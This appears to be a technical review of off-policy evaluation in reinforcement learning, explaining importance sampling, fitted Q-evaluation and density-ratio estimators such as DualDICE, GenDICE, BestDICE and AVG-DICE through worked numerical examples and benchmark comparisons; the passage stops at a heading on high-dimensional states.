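# Benchmarks for off-policy evaluation and the difficulty of estimating density ratios in high-dimensional state spaces

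## Estimating a policy's value from logged data

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a decision policy would perform, using only data that other policies collected. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Statisticians have long worked on nearly the same problem in medicine, where the policy is a rule for changing a patient's treatment as the patient's condition changes. Researchers have built benchmarks to compare the many estimators from both fields. Most are simulated tasks in which researchers can also run the policy and measure its actual performance. Density-ratio methods, a family of estimators with attractive theoretical properties, have done badly on many of these tasks. One possible cause is that the harder tasks need many variables to describe a state.

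### States, rewards and value

A thermostat decides once an hour whether to run a heater. The *state* is what it can measure at the start of the hour, here only whether the room is warm or cold. The *action* is to run the heater or leave it off. A *reward* scores the hour, giving 1 point for a warm room and 0 for a cold one, and subtracting 0.4 for fuel if the heater runs. A *policy* is the rule that picks the action from the state, perhaps with some randomness. Suppose an hour of heating always leaves the room warm for the next hour, and an hour without heating leaves it cold. The next state then depends only on the present state and action. This is the Markov property, and a problem that has it is a Markov decision process. A recorded run of states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*, or an *episode* if it has a definite end.

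The *value* of a policy $\pi$ is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns:

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten hours away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Starting in a cold room, the policy "always heat" earns −0.4 in the first hour and 0.6 in every hour after that, so its value is −0.4 + 0.6 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5. The *normalised value* multiplies this by $1-\gamma$, which gives 0.5, a figure on the same scale as a single hour's reward.

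There is a second route to the same 0.5. The *occupancy* of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends in each state, or in each state-action pair:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

"Always heat" spends its first hour in a cold room, and that hour has weight 0.1. Every later hour is warm, and together those hours have weight 0.9. Averaging the rewards with these weights gives 0.1 × (−0.4) + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.5. The two routes always agree. To see why, write the expected reward at each step as a sum over state-action pairs, and then add up over time first:

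$$(1-\gamma)V^\pi = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{s,a}P_\pi(s_t=s,a_t=a)\,r(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

So the normalised value is the average reward under the occupancy. Computing it requires knowing how often the policy visits each state-action pair and the average reward for that pair, but not the order of the visits. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) built a density-ratio estimator on this identity in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*.

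### Why evaluate a policy without running it

The most direct way to estimate a policy's value is to run it many times and average the results. This carries little risk for a thermostat, but in a hospital it could kill someone. Weng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine*, used intensive-care records to train policies that choose ventilator settings every four hours. Their reward favours a rise in blood oxygen when it is below 95% and penalises aggressive settings. They report that removing repeated text from the clinical notes leads to better policies, based on off-policy estimates from four different kinds of estimator. The policies were never used to treat patients. The agreement between the estimators is somewhat reassuring, though they all rely on the same records.

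In other fields, the motive for off-policy evaluation is more often money. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes how engineers working on recommender systems score candidate policies on historical data before trying them on live users. Jiang and Li point out in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) that running a policy of unknown quality in robotics is risky and therefore expensive.

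Estimating the value is difficult because the log comes from one policy, the *behaviour policy* $\pi_b$, and we want the value of another, the *target policy* $\pi$. Suppose the old thermostat turned the heater on or off at random each hour, with equal probability. Over a long log the room is warm half the time and the heater runs half the time, so the average reward is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. This is a good estimate of the old thermostat's value but a poor one for "always heat", whose normalised value is 0.5.

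Keeping only the hours in which the heater ran, when the old thermostat did what the new one would do, gives an average reward of 0.1, which is even further off. Half of those hours began in a cold room, but the room would rarely be cold under "always heat". Changing the policy changes the actions, which in turn change how often each state occurs, so an estimator has to correct for both changes.

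Every correction requires the data to meet some conditions. *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2022) lists two that matter in practice. The behaviour policy must sometimes take every action that the target policy might take, and nothing outside the recorded state may have influenced both the action and its outcome. A doctor who turns up the oxygen because a patient looks unwell, without recording this, breaks the second condition. The *coverage* of the data is how fully they contain the states and actions that the target policy would visit. For long sequences of decisions, coverage matters as much as the choice of estimator.

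### Four families of estimators

**Trajectory importance sampling** reweights the logged episodes so that, on average, they look like episodes from the target policy. For each logged step, divide the probability that the target policy would take the recorded action by the probability that the behaviour policy would. The episode's weight is the product of these ratios. With $N$ episodes of $T$ steps each, the estimate is

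$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho^i_{0:T-1}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r^i_t, \qquad \rho^i_{0:T-1} = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi(a^i_t\mid s^i_t)}{\pi_b(a^i_t\mid s^i_t)}$$

The physics of the room appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio between the episode's probabilities under the two policies, so it cancels, and the estimate doesn't require a model of how the room warms up. If the behaviour policy's probabilities are known, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many hypothetical logs. Its main source of error is variance, because a few episodes can carry nearly all the weight. A step-wise version usually reduces this variance by multiplying each reward only by the ratios up to that step.

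The weighted form divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$, which lowers the variance but introduces bias. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that with a single logged episode the weight cancels out, so the estimate is the return the behaviour policy earned in that episode. As episodes accumulate, the expected estimate moves from the behaviour policy's value towards the target's. The lower variance can still outweigh the bias, since an estimator's mean squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias. Another problem arises when the behaviour policy is a group of hospital clinicians, whose action probabilities are unknown. Weng and colleagues fit a model that imitates the clinicians and use its probabilities in the ratios, so any error in the model affects the weights.

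**Fitted Q-evaluation** (FQE) uses no weights at all. It estimates the function $Q(s,a)$, the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the target policy afterwards. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, proposed it as a series of ordinary regressions. Start from an arbitrary guess $Q_0$. For each logged transition, from state $s_i$ and action $a_i$ to reward $r_i$ and next state $s'_i$, compute a target number, and then fit a new function to those numbers:

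$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\,Q_{k-1}\big(s'_i,\pi(s'_i)\big), \qquad Q_k = \arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(s_i,a_i)-y_i\big)^2$$

The method repeats this step for $K$ rounds and averages $Q_K(s_0,\pi(s_0))$ over the starting states. For "always heat", with all estimates starting at zero, the estimated value of heating a warm room is 0.6 after one round and 1.14 after two, and it approaches 6. The estimate for heating a cold room therefore approaches −0.4 + 0.9 × 6 = 5, which is the correct value.

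FQE's errors come mostly from bias. Each $y_i$ depends on the value of the *target* policy's action in the next state, and the log may contain no example of that action there. The regression then extrapolates, and the error carries into the next round's targets. Bias also arises when no function in the chosen class is close to the true $Q$, and more data will not remove it. Jiang and Li consider bias the main weakness of regression-based estimates because its size is generally hard to determine from the data. However, FQE can work with less coverage than importance sampling. Uehara and colleagues explain that if the value is a simple function of a few features, the data need to cover only those features, not every state-action pair.

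**Learned-model simulation** fits a model of the environment and then runs the target policy inside it. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, train neural networks to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and action. They then generate artificial episodes and average the returns. With $M$ simulated episodes,

$$\hat V_{\text{model}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\hat r(\hat s^m_t,a^m_t), \qquad a^m_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s^m_t),\quad \hat s^m_{t+1}\sim\hat P(\cdot\mid\hat s^m_t,a^m_t)$$

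where $\hat P$ and $\hat r$ are the learned transition and reward models. With a handful of states, each of which turns up often in the log, this works very well: Jiang and Li cite earlier results showing low variance and negligible bias. The trouble starts when most states never appear in the log even once, and the model has to generalise. Each predicted state is the input to the next prediction, so small errors can build up until the simulated episode is somewhere the real system would never go.

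**Doubly robust estimators** start from a learned value function and use importance weights to correct it. Jiang and Li brought the idea to sequential problems from the one-step case. In the notation of Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat V(s^i_0) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\rho^i_{0:t}\Big[r^i_t-\hat Q(s^i_t,a^i_t)+\gamma\hat V(s^i_{t+1})\Big]$$

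where $\hat V(s)$ is the average of $\hat Q(s,a)$ over the target policy's actions. The square bracket is the surprise at step $t$: what the log shows, minus what $\hat Q$ predicted. If $\hat Q$ is correct, the surprises average out to zero and the first term is already right. If $\hat Q$ is wrong but the weights are correct, the second term removes the error on average. One of the two has to be right, hence the name.

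Setting $\hat Q$ to zero turns the formula back into step-wise importance sampling, so the remaining error comes from the weights. Jiang and Li prove that even a perfect $\hat Q$ can leave a large variance when rewards or transitions are random, because the weights magnify that randomness. Thomas and Brunskill therefore use the weighted form here too, and also blend the result with a purely model-based estimate. Capping the weights is also common, and again accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), which scores treatment policies against logged clinician decisions, clips the logarithm of the importance ratio and repeats the analysis without clipping as a check.

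### One value, or a choice among several

A hospital deciding whether a new policy beats current practice needs a reliable estimate of the policy's value, while an engineer with fifty versions of a policy and time to test only one just needs to know which is best. Fu and colleagues treat these as separate problems and describe the second, policy selection, as the way people commonly use off-policy evaluation in practice. The same estimator can be good at one and bad at the other. Underestimating every candidate's value by 0.2 doesn't change which one ranks highest, but smaller errors that differ between candidates can.

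An experiment in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows that policy selection can fail when the log includes every action but rarely reaches the states a target policy would visit. The true values of the candidate policies spanned only 0.34 reward units. When the log came from a single policy that randomised over all the actions, FQE's estimates had a correlation of −0.04 with the true values and underestimated the best policy by 0.23. That policy would have spent 75% of its time in states where one variable was below the first percentile of its logged values. A log from a mixture of past policies covered these states, and the error for the best policy shrank to 0.03.

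Selection can also extend from a fixed list of policies to a search over a whole class for the one with the highest estimate. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) treats this as a different problem, offline policy learning. Jiang and Li note that importance sampling and doubly robust estimates stay unbiased only if the target policy does not depend on the data used in the estimate. A policy tuned on a log will tend to look good on that log, so the evaluation needs data not used for tuning.

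### Long episodes

The product of ratios in trajectory importance sampling becomes a serious problem as episodes get longer. In the coin-tossing thermostat example, the target policy always heats, so each hour's ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 if the heater ran and 0 if it did not. If we split the log into days, a day's weight is $2^{24}$, about 16.8 million, if the heater ran for all 24 hours, and zero otherwise. The average weight is 1, as it should be, but a day with a non-zero weight occurs only about once in 46,000 years. Until one occurs, the estimate is zero. If one occurs in the first year, the estimate from that year's log is about 46,000 times too large.

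The weights also vary widely under a less extreme target policy, such as one that heats in 90% of hours whatever the state. The hourly ratio is then 1.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, so its average is 1 and its average square is 1.64. Over $T$ independent hours the average squared weight is $1.64^T$, which gives a variance of about 143,000 for a 24-hour day. A typical day, with the heater on for 12 hours, has a weight of about 0.000005. The variance grows exponentially with $T$ whenever the two policies differ, because a ratio that averages 1 but is not constant has an average square above 1, and multiplying the hourly ratios together raises that average square to the power $T$.

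The steps in a real problem are not independent, but the conclusion largely holds. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2020) proves that, under standard regularity conditions, the variance of the basic estimator grows at least exponentially with episode length. Nearly every weight shrinks towards zero, at a rate that depends on how far apart the two policies are, while rare, enormous weights keep the average from shrinking too. Step-wise weighting avoids this exponential growth if discounting shrinks later rewards at least as fast as the weights can grow. If the ratio at each step can be as large as 2, the discount factor must be 0.5 or less, far below what most applications use.

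Doubly robust estimators use the same weights, so they have the same problem. In the economics experiment above, the 500 logged trajectories had an effective sample size of about 1.5 after weighting, meaning that about 1.5 equally weighted trajectories would give a similar precision. FQE and learned models don't use a product of ratios, but they introduce a bias that is hard to measure.

Uehara and colleagues show that whether exponential growth can be avoided depends on the structure of the problem. If the next state may depend on the entire history and the policies differ persistently, the best achievable error of any well-behaved estimator grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the Markov property holds and the two policies visit similar enough states, the bound grows only with the square of the number of steps. Estimators based on trajectory weights do not use the Markov property,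 which makes long episodes manageable.

Density-ratio methods weight single state-action pairs according to occupancy. In the thermostat log, where a coin toss chose each action, each of the four pairs makes up a quarter of the hours. "Always heat" has an occupancy of 0.9 on heating a warm room, so those hours get a weight of 0.9/0.25 = 3.6. Hours of heating a cold room get 0.4, and the rest get zero. The average reweighted reward is 0.5, and the largest weight is 3.6 whether the episodes last a day or a year. Density ratios can also increase variance, as in a two-step problem constructed by Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, where exact ratios give a variance of 0.32, compared with 0.23 for ordinary trajectory weights. But for long episodes, they show that density ratios can reduce the growth of variance from exponential to quadratic in episode length, provided the ratios are bounded and known exactly.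 We can calculate the thermostat's ratios exactly because we know how the room's temperature changes, but with a real log we have to learn them from the data.

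## How density-ratio methods work

Density-ratio methods rest on one line of algebra. The normalised value is the average reward under the target policy's occupancy $d^\pi$. Write $d^D(s,a)$ for the frequency of a state-action pair in the data, then multiply and divide by it:

$$(1-\gamma)V^\pi=\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)=\sum_{s,a} d^D(s,a)\,\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}\,r(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[w(s,a)\,r\big],\qquad w=\frac{d^\pi}{d^D}$$

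The last expression is an average over logged rewards, each multiplied by its density ratio $w$. Anyone who knows $w$ can therefore estimate the value from the log alone. This works only if the log covers every state-action pair that the target policy visits.

### A two-state example

In a simple problem with two states, L and R, every episode starts in L, the action determines the next state, and each step spent in R earns a reward of 1. At every step, the behaviour policy chooses R with probability 0.5 and the target policy with probability 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first step, which is always in L, carries 0.1 of the total weight, and later steps carry the other 0.9. At each later step, the probability of being in R equals the policy's probability of choosing R. The occupancy of R is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 under the behaviour policy and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under the target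 policy.

| State | Behaviour policy's occupancy | Target policy's occupancy | State ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.345 |
| R | 0.45 | 0.81 | 1.8 |

The reward here depends only on the state, so the state ratios are enough. The average logged reward is 0.45, and reweighting gives 0.45 × 1.8 = 0.81, the target policy's normalised value. If the reward also depended on the action, we would multiply each state ratio by the action's ratio, which is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for choosing R and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for choosing L. The density ratios for choosing R and L would then be 3.24 and 0.36 in state R, and 0.62 and 0.07 in state L. By comparison, the trajectory weight of a 20-step episode can reach $1.8^{20}$, about 127,000.

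The denominator has to match the data we average. The figure of 0.45 discounts later steps. In a raw log of very long episodes, where every step counts equally, R accounts for half the steps. Its ratio is then 0.81/0.5 = 1.62, and the estimate is still 0.5 × 1.62 = 0.81.

### Balancing flows with a kernel

With a real log, we know neither occupancy. The standard methods for estimating a ratio of two distributions don't help, because they need samples from both and the log has none from the target policy's occupancy.

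What rescues the approach is that an occupancy has to balance. The time a policy spends in a state comes from episodes that start there and from arrivals out of the previous state:

$$d^\pi(s')=(1-\gamma)\,\mu_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

where $\mu_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $P$ gives the transition probabilities. For R, this reads 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and for L it reads 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

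Liu and colleagues turned the balance into a condition that we can check on a log. Let $w(s)$ be a guess at the state ratio, substitute $w(s)\,d^D(s)$ for $d^\pi(s)$, and average the difference between the two sides using any function $f$ of the state:

$$L(w,f)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}[f(s_0)]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_D\Big[w(s)\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}f(s')\Big]-\mathbb{E}_D[w(s)f(s)]$$

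This mismatch is zero for every $f$ exactly when $w$ is the true ratio. For example, suppose we guess $w=1$ in both states, which applies no correction, and let $f$ be 1 in R and 0 in L. The three terms are 0, 0.81 and 0.45, so the mismatch is 0.36.

This mismatch equals the error of the uncorrected estimate, 0.81 − 0.45. Liu and colleagues prove that the two are equal when $f$ is the target policy's value function. In the example, the value function is 8.1 in L and 9.1 in R, which is our $f$ plus a constant, and the constant doesn't affect the mismatch. The estimator therefore minimizes, over $w$, the largest mismatch across a class of functions. Ideally the class includes the value function, but this is hard to ensure because the value function is unknown.

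Their choice of class makes the worst case easy to compute. A kernel $k(s,\bar s)$ is a measure of how similar two states are, and it defines a class of functions that take similar values on similar states. Without discounting, the largest squared mismatch over functions of bounded size in that class is

$$\max_f L(w,f)^2=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\,\bar\Delta\;k(s',\bar s')\big],\qquad \Delta=w(s)\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}-w(s')$$

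The average is taken over pairs of logged transitions, and $\bar\Delta$ is the same quantity for the second transition. There is no longer a search over $f$, so only $w$ has to be trained. When states are continuous, $w$ is a neural network.

The kernel is the method's weak point. Liu and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off with distance, and set its width to the median distance between logged states. If the width is far too large, every pair of states counts as similar, and the formula reduces to the square of the average $\Delta$, which can be zero for many wrong ratios. If the width is far too small, each transition counts as similar only to itself, and the formula penalises $\Delta^2$ on each transition separately. This penalises even the true ratio, which leaves a non-zero $\Delta$ on single transitions and only makes the average over arrivals in the same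 state vanish. The kernel has to pool enough arrivals to average out this noise without grouping states that need different ratios.

On Taxi, a grid world with 2,000 states in which a driver collects and delivers passengers, the method was almost as accurate as averaging over episodes of the target policy. As episodes grew longer, its error fell while that of importance sampling rose. It also generally beat weighted importance sampling on Pendulum, which has three state variables, and on a simulation of traffic lights. However, the method assumes a single behaviour policy with known action probabilities, and the ratio $\pi/\pi_b$ in the loss can be very noisy if the policies differ a lot.

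### DualDICE and the saddle point

Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, removed the behaviour policy's probabilities from the problem. Their starting point is that $\tfrac12 m x^2-nx$ is smallest at $x=n/m$. Take $m$ to be the data frequency of a state-action pair and $n$ to be its occupancy under the target policy, and add up over all pairs:

$$\min_x\ \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[x(s,a)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[x(s,a)\big]$$

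This objective is convex, and its minimiser is the density ratio. In the two-state example, R contributes $\tfrac12(0.45)x^2-0.81x$, which is smallest at 1.8.

The trouble is the second average, which is over the occupancy we have no samples from. A change of variables gets rid of it. Treat $x$ as if it were a reward, and let $\nu$ be the target policy's value function for that reward:

$$\nu(s,a)=x(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'\sim\pi}\big[\nu(s',a')\big]$$

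As with the thermostat, the average reward under the occupancy equals $(1-\gamma)$ times the value at the start. So $\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[x]$ becomes $(1-\gamma)\mathbb{E}[\nu(s_0,a_0)]$, which requires only starting states and the target policy's actions in them. The objective is now

$$\min_\nu\ \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]\big)^2\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(s_0,a_0)\big]$$

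and the bracket inside the square, evaluated at the best $\nu$, is the density ratio. If we work with states alone in the example, $\nu$ is 15.24 in L and 16.69 in R. Subtracting the discounted expected next value from 16.69 gives 16.69 − 0.9 × (0.9 × 16.69 + 0.1 × 15.24) = 1.8.

One obstacle remains. The square contains an expectation over next states, while the log usually holds a single next state for each pair. The square of one noisy draw is too large on average, by exactly the variance of the draw. Nachum and colleagues avoid squaring it by using the identity $\tfrac12y^2=\max_\zeta\,(y\zeta-\tfrac12\zeta^2)$. With a separate $\zeta$ for each pair, this turns the minimisation into a saddle-point problem over two functions:

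$$\min_\nu\max_\zeta\ \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(\nu(s,a)-\gamma\nu(s',a')\big)\zeta(s,a)-\tfrac12\zeta(s,a)^2\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(s_0,a_0)\big]$$

In practice, $\nu$ and $\zeta$ are neural networks. Training adjusts $\nu$ to lower the objective and $\zeta$ to raise it. At the solution, $\zeta$ is the density ratio, and the estimate is the average of $\zeta(s,a)\,r$ over the logged data. The formula does not include the behaviour policy, so the data can come from any mixture of unknown policies.

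On Taxi, where matrix algebra gives the exact solution, DualDICE performed about as well as the earlier approach. Nachum and colleagues also tested it on two tasks that needed neural networks, Cartpole and Reacher. In Cartpole, a cart balances a pole and the state has 4 variables. Reacher uses a jointed robot arm, and its standard version has 11 state variables. No suitable kernel was readily available for these tasks, so they left out the kernel method and compared DualDICE with COP-TD, an older method that updates each state's ratio from that of the previous state. DualDICE gave stable and accurate estimates on both tasks, while COP-TD did poorly on Cartpole and learned nothing useful on Reacher.

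The ratios in the Reacher test were fairly easy to learn because the behaviour policy covered the target policy's actions well. Both policies aimed at the same action in every state and differed only in the random noise around it, which had a standard deviation of 0.1 for the target policy and up to 0.4 for the behaviour policy. On a small grid task, replacing the square in the objective with a power of 1.5 gave the best estimates, and the Cartpole and Reacher results use that version.

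### The scale of the ratio and the stability of training

DualDICE works less well as the discount factor approaches 1, because $\nu$ grows while the ratios do not. Raising the discount factor in the two-state example to 0.99 makes $\nu$ about 163 in L and 164 in R, but the ratios we want to recover from it are 0.22 and 1.8. A 1% error in $\nu$ is then nearly as large as the bigger ratio. At a discount factor of exactly 1, the change of variables no longer works.

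*GenDICE* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) dropped the change of variables. It searches directly for ratios that make the two sides of the balance equation agree, and measures the disagreement with a chi-squared divergence. Without discounting, the starting-state term vanishes and the balance equation does not fix the scale of the ratios. If one set of ratios satisfies the equation, so does any multiple of it, including all zeros. In the undiscounted example, state ratios of 1.8 and 0.2 satisfy the equation and give the correct average reward of 0.9. Ratios of 3.6 and 0.4 also satisfy it but give 1.8, which is impossible when no reward exceeds 1.

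Density ratios must average 1 over the data, so GenDICE adds the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\mathbb{E}_D[w]-1)^2$ to rule out trivial solutions. In theory, any positive $\lambda$ is enough. In experiments without the penalty, training drifted to a trivial solution. With it, GenDICE stayed stable at discount factors from 0.95 to 1 and had lower errors than DualDICE on Reacher and on HalfCheetah, a running robot whose standard version has 17 state variables.

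The theory behind GenDICE also requires every ratio to be non-negative, so the method squares the network's output. *GradientDICE* (Zhang, Liu and Whiteson, 2020) showed that squaring undermines the optimisation, using a counterexample with one state, two actions and identical policies, where both ratios should be 1. Squaring creates a point where both ratios and all gradients are 0, so training that reaches this point stays there. GradientDICE measures the imbalance with a weighted squared distance, which does not require non-negative ratios. It provably converges when the ratio is a linear function of fixed features, but the proof does not extend to neural networks.

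In experiments, GradientDICE improved modestly on GenDICE. On a chain of 13 states, its final error was lower at 4 of 6 discount factors when the ratios were stored in a table, and at 5 of 6 with linear features. On Reacher, the two methods ended with similar errors, although GradientDICE's fluctuated less during training. The Reacher results used the settings that minimised error against the true value, which is unknown to anyone who has only logged data.

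Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via the Regularized Lagrangian*, then showed that all three methods solve variants of one problem. Maximise the average reward over all occupancies that satisfy the balance equations, and attach a multiplier to each equation. At the solution the multipliers turn out to be the values $Q(s,a)$, and the whole problem reads

$$\max_\zeta\min_Q\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_0,a_0)\big]+\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\zeta(s,a)\big(r+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

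In this bare form, the objective is hard to train because it is linear in each of $\zeta$ and $Q$, so there is no curvature to slow either of them down near the solution. The simplest problem of this kind is to minimise $xy$ over $x$ and maximise it over $y$, with the solution at $x=y=0$. With a step size of 0.1, each simultaneous gradient step moves the point 0.5% further from the solution, and after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times as far away as at the start. Subtracting $\tfrac12y^2$ keeps the solution in the same place but makes the path spiral inwards by nearly 5% a step. Training two neural networks on noisy samples is much less predictable, but it has the same tendency to circle.

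BestDICE, the variant that Yang and colleagues recommend, subtracts a convex penalty on the density ratio $\zeta$ from the objective. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, the penalty does not bias the ratio, because the balance equations have only one solution. BestDICE also includes the normalisation constraint from GenDICE and forces the ratio to be positive by squaring. In tests on a grid world, Cartpole and Reacher, removing either constraint made training less stable and the estimates less accurate, even at discount factors below 1, where the theory requires neither. GradientDICE was designed to avoid squaring, which removes the convergence guarantee, but that guarantee would not have applied to neural networks anyway.

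The same training run yields three estimates of the value: one from $\zeta$, one from $Q$ at the starting states, and a doubly robust combination of the two. The estimate from $\zeta$ was consistently the best. The combination had a higher variance, presumably because both $\zeta$ and $Q$ were wrong. The estimate from $\zeta$ was also less sensitive to changes in the reward. In the grid world with linear functions, multiplying the rewards by 10 or 100 hardly affected it, but the estimate from $Q$ no longer converged in the same number of steps. These results favour density ratios only over a $Q$ learned by saddle-point training, because the comparison did not include FQE, which learns $Q$ by ordinary regression.

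### Replacing the saddle point with regression

Wen, Dai and colleagues (2020) developed the variational power method for undiscounted problems in *Batch Stationary Distribution Estimation*. It does not need a second network. If a policy runs for long enough, the distribution of states usually settles, regardless of where it began. The method imitates this process with weights. It starts with a ratio of 1 for every state-action pair, calculates how much weight would arrive at each pair after one step of the target policy, and divides by the pair's frequency in the data. It then repeats the calculation with the new ratios.

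In the undiscounted two-state example, each of the four state-action pairs makes up a quarter of a long log. The first round assigns a ratio of 1.8 to the pairs with action R and 0.2 to the others. The second round gives the exact ratios. In state R, they are 3.24 for action R and 0.36 for the other action, and in state L they are 0.36 and 0.04, respectively. The method converges this quickly because the next state depends only on the action. It needs many more rounds when the influence of the starting state fades slowly.

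With continuous states, each round becomes a regression-like problem:

$$w_{k+1}=\arg\min_{w\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[w(s,a)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_{D,\,a'\sim\pi}\big[w_k(s,a)\,w(s',a')\big]$$

Each round of the power method minimizes DualDICE's convex objective, using the previous round's ratios to make up for the missing samples from the target policy. The procedure resembles FQE run in the opposite direction, since it passes weight forward from the current state to the next, whereas FQE passes values back.

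Errors can build up when the update is repeated. An exact update preserves the average ratio, but an approximate one may not, and if each round inflates the average by 1%, it will be 2.7 times too large after 100 rounds. Wen and colleagues therefore force the average to equal 1 in every round, which adds one number to optimise. Errors due to limited data can accumulate in the same way, so the method moves only part of the way to the new ratios each time, in smaller and smaller steps. They prove that this damped version converges under mild conditions, but they do not establish how well a neural network solves each round.

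Che, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *AVG-DICE*, went further and reduced the whole problem to a single regression. Their method, also known as Average-DICE, returns to the products of action ratios used in trajectory importance sampling. For every logged visit to a state, take the product of the action ratios up to that point and discount it. The average of these numbers over all visits to the state, suitably scaled, is the state ratio:

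$$\frac{d^\pi(s)}{d^D(s)}\approx\frac{n}{K}\,(1-\gamma)\;\underset{\text{visits to }s}{\text{average}}\Big[\gamma^{t}\,\rho_{0:t-1}\Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of logged transitions, $K$ is the number of episodes, and $d^D$ is the raw frequency of the state in the log.

Suppose the episodes in the two-state example last 100 steps. When the state is R, the last action was R, which has a ratio of 1.8. The earlier ratios average 1, so the product averages 1.8. The discount $0.9^t$ averages 0.0909 over steps 1 to 99. The formula therefore gives 100 × 0.1 × 1.8 × 0.0909 = 1.636 for R. Since R makes up 49.5% of the log, the estimate is 0.495 × 1.636 = 0.81.

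Continuous states almost never recur, so AVG-DICE trains a network to predict the discounted product from the state. A penalty keeps the average ratio near 1, which again adds only one number to optimise. Without this penalty, the network learned a useful ratio only on CartPole.

The regression is simple, but its targets vary as widely as trajectory weights. In the two-state example, a target at step 20 can be as large as $(1.8\times0.9)^{20}$, about 15,500, and the average squared target grows by about a third with every step. The unbiasedness proof in *AVG-DICE* implies that averaging the targets by state gives the same final estimate as step-wise importance sampling if we can count visits to each state and the reward depends only on the state. Any reduction in variance has to come from the network, which smooths the targets across similar states, and from the penalties. The paper's printed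 value formula multiplies each reward by the state ratio alone, which is exact only if the reward does not depend on the action.

Che and colleagues tested AVG-DICE on CartPole, Acrobot, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker, whose standard versions have 4, 6, 11, 17 and 17 state variables. Each log had 4,000 transitions in episodes of 100 steps, and the discount factor was 0.95. The behaviour policy was the target policy with 30% random actions in the first two tasks and twice the variance in the robot tasks. Most existing density-ratio methods, including BestDICE, did worse than off-policy temporal-difference learning, a value-function method closely related to FQE. Only SR-DICE, which builds the ratio from features learned in advance, was comparable. AVG-DICE had the lowest error on most tasks and roughly tied with the best on CartPole and Hopper.

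These results show no sign that AVG-DICE does worse relative to the other methods as the number of state variables grows, since its ties were on tasks with 4 and 11 variables and it led on both tasks with 17. But the five tasks differ in many other ways, so they are weak evidence about the effect of dimension. The comparison also favoured AVG-DICE, because Che and colleagues tuned it for this setting using the true values, while BestDICE and SR-DICE ran with the hyperparameters from their original papers.

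The advantage was fragile outside that setting. When the discount factor changed but the other settings stayed the same, AVG-DICE did worse than both temporal-difference learning and SR-DICE on Walker. Its accuracy also dropped on all three robot tasks when episodes lasted 200 steps. Che and colleagues suggest that the heavily discounted targets late in an episode become too small to learn from, or that 4,000 transitions contain too few episodes of that length. Another plausible cause is the growing variance of the products, the same problem with long episodes that density ratios were meant to solve.

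## What theory predicts about high-dimensional states

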